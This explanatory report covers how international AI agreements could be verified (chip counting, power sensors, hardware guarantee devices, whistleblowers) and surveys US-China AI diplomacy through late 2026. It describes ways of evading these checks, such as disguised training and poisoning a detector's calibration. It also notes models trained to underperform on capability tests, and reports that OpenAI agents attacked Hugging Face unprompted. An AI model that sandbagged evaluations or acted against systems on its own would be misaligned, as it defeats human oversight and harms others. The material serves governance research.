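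American leaders worry about undetected cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether the United States could pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on.

### Two tests for dual-use technology

Whether governments can reach these detection rates depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from civilian ones and how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to get closer. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who get close will also see many things unrelated to the agreement.

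They applied these tests to 24 weapons technologies. The same nuclear plant can make fuel for power stations or bombs, so its purpose is hard to tell from outside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so governments could let inspectors in without revealing much else. Warships are part of a large shipping industry, but their guns and armour make them easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors.

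Anti-satellite weapons fail both tests. A net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a weapon for seizing an enemy satellite, and both armies and companies use satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", in which governments almost never reached agreements, and they expect AI to fall into it.

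That prediction deserves weight, but it depends on how the two scholars themselves classified each technology, and it treats AI as a single thing even though its parts differ a lot.

| What a rival would check | Can it tell permitted from forbidden? | How widely used is it? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Hardly, since the same weights can repair software or attack it | Almost everywhere, and copies are cheap | Poor |
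| AI chips | It can count them, but not see what they compute | Widely, though few factories make the best ones | Moderate |
| Large data centres | It can often find the building, but not see the work inside | Widely, and one site may serve hospitals, banks and armies | Moderate |
| End uses | Sometimes, after the event | Depends on the use | Good only where the effects are visible |

A safety agreement that capped training would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, but not military models from civilian ones. The first distinction is easier because it depends on quantities rather than intentions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that arms control relies on physical measurements, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour in advance.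 This is a good objection to any treaty that regulates the properties of models, but a weaker one to a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips and measure the current they draw.

Data centres have much in common with nuclear plants. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by themselves, but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. Inspecting a data centre could give away more than inspecting a nuclear plant, however, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

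Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology fails both tests. Governments would watch for a forbidden act, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, and respond to it. This avoids inspections, but the response comes only after the damage. Responding late may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be little help after a permanent loss of control.

### The main methods

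*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A government has to show that it has described its declared computing accurately, and that it is doing no undeclared large-scale computing in either known or hidden data centres. The paper's proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The table compares the main methods.

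| Method | What it detects | How to evade it | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Chips that leave or join declared sites | Keep chips off the register | Size and layout of sites | Usable now, with access |
| Remote location checks | Chips that have moved | Steal a chip's secret key | Rough location | Needs more secure chips |
| Re-running declared work | False records | Fake or padded records | Code, data and weights | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
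| Power sensors | Training where only other work is allowed | Disguise the training | Few | Tests on one chip, and simulations |
| Network taps | Undeclared results leaving a site | Keep the results inside | Few | Design only |
| Devices built into chips | Breaches of many rules on computing | Tampering, back doors, chips without the device | Few, if the device works | Secure versions need years of work |
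| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially anything, including hidden sites | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Whatever staff know | Usable now |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would begin with a register in which each government declares its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Other inspectors would watch the factories so that every new chip is registered. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include checks built into chips.

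Even the simple parts of verification need some preparation. Nuclear inspectors use tamper-resistant cameras, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that these are not commercially available. It suggests an ordinary security camera that seems suitable, though the product documents do not show whether it records the time and place in each image.

Governments could also check a chip's approximate location remotely. Trusted servers around the world would send the chip messages and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delaying a reply can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another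 device answer in the chip's place.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because very few companies make advanced chips and a hidden data centre may be hard to spot. But a register of chips can miss those that a government bought before the agreement or made in secret. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. If a government can hide enough chips, inspecting its declared sites will not show whether it is complying.

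### Checking the declared work

Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are used for, so researchers propose that the operator record which job each chip performed and for how long. The other side then picks some of the jobs at random and re-runs parts of them in a data centre both governments trust, to see whether the results match. Finally, it adds up the time it has not verified and checks whether that would be enough for a forbidden training run.

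Small gaps in verification can add up. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checks account for 95% of them, 3.6 million are left unaccounted for. A forbidden run that needs 10 million chip-hours could fit into the unaccounted hours from three months.

Re-running work also requires the operator to hand over its code, data and perhaps weights, at least to the trusted data centre. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Operators might also invent records that pass a partial re-run, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

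Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to make the records harder to falsify. It sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and computes a digital fingerprint of everything that passes through. The operator keeps the original data, and the auditor gets only the fingerprints. Later the auditor picks some fingerprints and asks the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The design uses glass splitters that divide the light in a cable, so the operator can confirm that nothing except fingerprints reaches the auditor.

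The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for several months, but nobody had built one when they published the design. The device would make it hard to send the results of forbidden work out of the data centre over the cables, but it would not stop the work itself. It would do little to deter a government willing to use a forbidden model inside the building. Guards would also have to make sure nobody carried out a disk or installed a hidden link.

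### Measuring power

Chips that are training a model draw power in a recognisable pattern. Each chip repeatedly processes data, calculates how to improve the model and updates the weights. The update draws less power than the other steps, which causes a short dip. In a large data centre, chips that train together also pause about once a second to exchange results, so the power use of the whole site rises and falls.

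Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. Their software distinguished training from the use of finished models and from non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. When they disguised the training in four ways, the software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even without earlier examples of them. The fourth, which hid small updates to an add-on among ordinary use of the model, was detected only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a dip in the signal raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so a real cheat might find another disguise that evades it. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

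*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026) took the opposite approach. Kimpson's software learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or demand stronger evidence before acting.

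Kimpson also found a way to make the system miss hidden training. The system sets its alarm level using recordings of permitted work, and this test used 340 of them, each five seconds long. When he added 18 recordings of training, the system completely missed one form of hidden training. It still detected undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a quick test. A government may therefore need to interfere only once, while inspectors are setting up their equipment.

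Power meters at the entrance to a data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When the operator did not try to hide training, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise also required about two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

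The 87% detection rate is above the 75% needed in the game when e = 1 and p = 0.2. But the power data were simulated, and no one has tried this meter on a real data centre. The meter also detects only training in which the chips work in step. Kulp and Baker helped write the 2025 report that proposed power sensors, so researchers in this small field are partly testing their own ideas. It would be better to have the sensors tested by an outside team with a reason to make them fail.

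### Devices built into chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building verification into the hardware. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The processor can count the chip's calculations and combine its count with those of other chips. It then signs a statement, such as that a training run stayed below the agreed limit, without revealing the exact number. If anyone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys so that it can no longer sign anything. It could also disable the chip.

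If it worked, such a device would remove much of the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early ones may have to compromise on security. A related technology already protects data inside some AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, reports that current versions do not cover work spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

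The device could also measure how capable a model is, for instance by running an agreed test without showing anyone the weights. But it could prove only that the test was run, and developers might have trained the model to do badly on it. Petrie and colleagues regard this as a very difficult unsolved problem.

Both governments would have to believe that the device had no back door. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could each make a guarantee processor and put both in the same case, with the chip shutting down if the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also take random devices apart. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least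 one compromised device if 1,000 were compromised, but less than a 10% chance if only 100 were. This might deter a government from cheating on a huge training run, but it would do little against theft, because a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

### Asking the people who know

A frontier AI project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal a violation. An agreement could give them a confidential way to report one, and inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers. These methods need no new technology and could reveal a hidden data centre that has no meter attached.

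Large conspiracies are, in theory, hard to keep secret. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, that probability would fall to 18%. Yet the vast Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years.

Whistleblowing would probably reveal more about democracies than about dictatorships, since an American engineer who reports a violation risks less than a Chinese one. An agreement that relied on it would therefore constrain democracies more than dictatorships. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but it is hard to guarantee protection to someone whose family remains in the country.

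### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: features inside chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. If the layers were completely independent, each would need only about a 15% chance of catching a cheat for the six together to have a 62.5% chance.

A secret data centre full of unregistered chips can defeat several of these layers, because it has no taps, sensors or guarantee processors. That leaves the three layers that depend on people and spies, each of which would need about a 28% chance of detecting it. Better sensors are therefore most useful against cheating at known sites, and they may encourage a determined government to cheat elsewhere. Even so, moving to a secret site makes cheating slower and more expensive, because the government has to divert the chips, build the site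 and find enough people it can trust.

### Would governments allow it?

A ruler may keep inspectors out to protect his surveillance systems or his own security, even if he is complying with the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Iraq shows the danger of this, since Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mostly to protect himself. Such a ruler might be more willing to accept a power meter outside a data center, which would reveal less than an inspector inside.

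Open societies have their own fears about inspection. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also thought inspections could show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack. An American AI company has more to lose from espionage than a West German power station did, since its model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. But journalists and company reports already reveal a lot about American data centres, so the United States might learn more from mutual inspection than China would.

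Inspections of AI training would not reveal most domestic surveillance. Police facial recognition uses finished models, so a power sensor would classify it as permitted work, if the sensor measured it at all. A ruler could therefore comply with every limit on training while using AI to track his opponents. This might make him more willing to sign an agreement, but the agreement would not protect his opponents from surveillance.

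The checks could also help a leader misuse AI. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and that new lie-detection technology for interviewing staff would be open to abuse. If a government controlled the rules of a guarantee processor, which can block forbidden training, it could also use the processor to block an opposition newspaper's computers. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider requiring several states to approve any change to the rules. That would protect people better than letting one government decide, unless all the governments with a vote wanted the same power over their own citizens.

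## What have the United States, China and other governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed in writing that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that officials should keep talking about AI, and that each side should be able to warn the other of serious incidents. The American side says the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military operations, but no written statement includes this. The two countries have not yet agreed to any limit on AI that would need inspectors or sensors to check it. Larger groups of countries have signed longer documents, most of which oblige them to do very little.

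| Arrangement | Who joined | What it asks of them | In writing? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperate on research into AI risks | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain and the EU, but not China | Protect human rights when public bodies use AI | Yes, as a treaty | Members report to one another |
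| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | US, China | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Make AI open, inclusive and safe | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | Discuss AI once a year | Yes | Nothing to check |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 countries, but not the US or China | Keep humans responsible for military AI | Yes | No |
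| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | Meet, and warn of serious incidents | Yes, in separate accounts | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US, China | Involve humans in major military operations | No | No |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Such joint warnings from rivals are unusual, but the declaration was not binding. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also backed official testing of new models before release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement there.

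The positions changed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit statement while the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a new industry. British officials complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain refused because it did not want to annoy Washington, which the British government denied.

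A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both signed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, along with more than 80 other governments. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing the declaration did not contradict this position, because it was voluntary and imposed no rules.

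The European Union has the strongest AI rules that several countries share. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries and lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But neither the act nor the Council of Europe's convention covers military and national security uses, which are the ones rival governments fear most.

### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

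In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI every year, and an annual dialogue between governments. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military AI. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" by the UN.

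The United States probably has more to lose than China from rules made at the UN. It leads in AI, so strict rules would bind its companies first. Developing countries that want a larger share of the technology also have a majority of the votes. China risks little by supporting the UN's role and gains goodwill from those countries.

Several governments have held up talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Members of a UN treaty on conventional weapons have discussed them since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so one country can block a result. Russia has repeatedly opposed new binding rules. China says it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that a weapon a human could switch off would not be covered. In late 2025, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that urged the treaty's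 members to finish their work, though it had supported a similar resolution in 2023. More than 150 countries voted for the 2025 resolution, but a General Assembly majority cannot override one country's objection in the treaty talks.

Governments also hold a separate series of summits on military AI. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that humans must remain responsible for weapons that use AI. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted sensible restrictions but feared falling behind their adversaries. China and the United States declined to sign. According to the American account, their presidents privately agreed to something quite similar nine months later.

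### Human control of nuclear weapons

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that Chinese and American officials should discuss the dangers of AI. The officials first met in Switzerland in 2024, and the United States sent a large delegation. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls on chips.

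Later that year, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system that detects incoming missiles and alerts the president to an attack would be consistent with the published wording, even though its warning might largely determine his decision. Neither government can check that the other is complying, because it would have to see the other's launch procedures, which are among that country's most closely guarded secrets.

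Trump's administration does not seem to have disowned the sentence, but it let the talks lapse until Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in the spring of 2026. Even that May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. Within five months, the two governments had agreed to talk.

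### The September dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026 Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent described this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Greer said export controls on chips were not up for discussion, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue. The official Chinese summary listed AI among the subjects but did not mention Bessent's proposal.

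China had accepted it by the end of Xi's visit to the White House that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September announcing a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The fact sheet was one government's summary, not a text both had signed. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), which came out shortly before the fact sheet, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

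The Chinese account matches the American one on the main points. A caption in Caixin's *China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next* (2026) lists the same channel, the same exchange on risks and benefits, and the same November date. However, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Chinese officials and media still call it AI. The White House also presented the dialogue as a result of the summit, but Yicai's *Commerce ministry: first AI dialogue held under trade talks* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first round had already taken place within the two countries' trade talks.

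The dialogue is part of the trade talks, whose officials already meet regularly. This helps to keep it going, but a quarrel over tariffs could end both. The arrangement also puts trade negotiators in charge of a subject that needs people who understand how AI systems fail. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the dialogue would probably need its own technical staff.

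The leaders' public remarks differed more than the documents did. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This was a considerable change from 2024, when his officials treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem.

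Neither government has said which incidents the channel would cover. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided them into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents. A government that has launched an attack will not announce it, and it could use the channel to pass the attack off as an accident. The other side would then have to judge the claim from evidence it collected itself. Triolo thought the channel could still be useful during a crisis, if both sides trusted it to protect sensitive information.

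Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thinks China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

### Chip controls in the week of the summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is a company headquartered in the United States. The rule also covers certain foreign data centres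 that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The department issued guidance on 1 December telling some operators already renting to Chinese companies that they needed permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

US curbs on overseas computing could seriously slow some Chinese developers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to foreign computing power. Another source told Reuters that the rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship model, already late, until 2027. Other developers are less exposed because they use more chips inside China, including some made by Huawei. Triolo thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's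 chips can sustain the long training runs that leading models need.

In effect, the United States is trying to impose on China alone the kind of limit on computing power that an agreement would impose on both. This could slow the race for a while, but China has no say in the limit and the United States accepts no matching one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects China to fall further behind in the near term but to become less vulnerable to foreign controls. The American approach may also make a later agreement harder to verify, because a country that makes its own chips can keep them off an international register more easily than one that buys them from Nvidia.

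China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Xi was milder in Shenzhen. Official accounts quoted him as saying that the two sides should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve. Neither the Chinese summary of the meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that AI makes. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *O životě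 a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems.

The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have agreed to the military rule in conversation but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific. In 2024, both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons, so each could quote it to the other. If a Chinese drone swarm attacked without human approval, the United States could cite only a television interview with its own treasury secretary as evidence that China had agreed to the military rule.

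Bessent also described the rule in two ways. In The Straits Times he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would be a big change, because warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, since a human would react too slowly. The second might change nothing, because neither government is known to want software to start a war by itself. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

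The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI to help them act faster. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. A government could speed up decisions and still keep a human in charge, but an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target has only a formal role in the decision. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

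Trump made his remark against "globalist regulation" on the day he met Xi, but he also told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are easier to reconcile if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies and is willing to make a direct deal with China. His government voted against the UN panel but proposed the incident channel itself, which fits that reading. China has been more comfortable with broad international declarations than with direct deals. It readily signs the declarations, but when the United States raised a specific concern in Switzerland, China responded by complaining about chips. Each government seems to prefer the kind of agreement in which it expects to give up less.

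### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the work had begun. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Hong Kong report, said he planned to make AI a focus of consultations with China in Shenzhen. On 24 November, after the leaders had left, Caixin still described the next round as due that month. United Daily News' *China-US AI dialogue to begin* (2026), from Taiwan, gave the date as 27 November and said both governments had confirmed it.

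By early December there appeared to be no public account of a meeting on that day, and no announcement that officials had postponed or cancelled it. The officials may have met quietly, or decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was enough, but the silence is a mildly bad sign because other parts of the trade talks were publicised promptly. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officials discussed agriculture in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that China's commerce ministry announced the talks the next day.

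There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. The United States also lacks a national system requiring companies to report AI incidents to the government, which Triolo considers a necessary first step. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only to a state office. An American company could therefore cause an accident in China without either government hearing about it for weeks, much as happened with the intrusion in Australia.

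Meanwhile the trade dispute has eased in some respects and worsened in others. China extended its suspension of a ban on selling several critical minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. The tariff truce ends on 10 January. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *China responds to Washington's warning to companies ahead of Miami summit* (2026).

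### How much depends on two men?

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". CNA quotes the remark as reassurance, but it also points to the weakness of their understanding, which may not outlast either man's leadership. There is no text to withdraw from, so a later president could let the understanding lapse without announcing anything, as happened with the first AI talks after Biden left office. Xi has led China throughout, and nobody knows whether his successor would regard a private remark to Trump as binding.

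Below the two presidents, a lot depends on Bessent. He leads the AI dialogue with He Lifeng and is the only source for the terms of the Shenzhen understanding. Mint reports that his department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the November chip rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. One person can offer China cooperation on safety and restrict its access to chips in the same month. This might help him trade one for the other, but Greer's decision to keep export controls out of the September talks suggests that the Americans do not want that trade. Beijing may suspect that the dialogue is meant to keep China calm while the restrictions tighten.

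Chinese officials also have to guess which part of the American government speaks for Trump. In November, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, had been slow to restrict exports of some Nvidia chips to China. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She thinks Chinese officials see an internal fight and don't know whom to talk to. Bessent has since played down the dispute and said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions, which, if true, makes the policy depend even more on Trump.

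The midterm elections of 3 November weakened Trump by giving Democrats both chambers of Congress, and Guo thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. This is a bigger problem for trade than for the AI understandings, because a president can open a telephone line or send officials to a meeting without a vote, and can veto bills he dislikes. But Congress can still worsen relations with China. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would probably see this as a red line. Lee also said Beijing regards Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, so it may be reluctant to rely on any arrangement that might not outlast his presidency.

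A Democratic Congress could also make agreement easier. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Few of her colleagues may go that far, but a law requiring companies to report AI incidents would provide information to share through the channel. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, which aims to preserve human judgement and accountability when the American military uses AI. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would give part of the Shenzhen understanding a legal basis in the United States that did not depend on Trump.

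## Should democracies negotiate with governments that misuse AI, or try to stay ahead of them?

Democracies can do both, and most people who have written at length on the question want some of each. They disagree about which should come first and whether a binding agreement with an authoritarian government is worth having. Staying ahead gives democracies less time than its supporters hope, and deterrence requires much of the same information as an agreement. The arguments against treaties apply most strongly to broad ones. Narrow agreements on dangers that threaten both sides look like the best option, but they would not help people whose own governments use AI against them.

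### Lead first, then bargain

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has defended this position for longer than most, and his version of it has changed a lot. In October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and use its AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its remaining adversaries were isolated and found it better to stop competing. The entente would negotiate with them only at that stage, when little would be left to settle.

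In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, Amodei defended chip controls by arguing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Murrell, 2025, *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle*). A year later he put more weight on accidents. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

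By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits for companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". These steps did not have to happen strictly in order, so talks with China no longer had to wait until democracies had won the AI race. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its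 export controls.

Amodei has consistently wanted democracies to stay ahead, but his reasons have changed. In 2024 he wanted the lead to make adversaries give up, whereas by 2026 he wanted it mainly so that democracies could build AI more slowly. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, similarly thinks the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to prioritise safety, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. In *The Bitter Struggle*, Buchanan and Collins (2026) argue that democracies must not lose this contest, but that how they win may matter most.

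The plan's main appeal is that it can start without China's consent. A government with a secure lead also has more room to be careful, as the race models predict. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, add in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

But the lead may be too short to pay for much caution. Let L be the American lead in months, r the speed of American progress and c the speed of Chinese progress, where 1 is full American speed. If c is greater than r, then:

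time until China catches up = L / (c − r)

delay gained by then = (1 − r)L / (c − r)

If China keeps going at full speed (c = 1), the delay equals L, no matter how gently the United States slows down. The table uses a lead of seven months, the top of the range of estimates for open Chinese models.

| American speed | Chinese speed | When China catches up | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | After 14 months | 7 months |
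| Half | Three-quarters | After 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | Half | Never | 6 months for every year |

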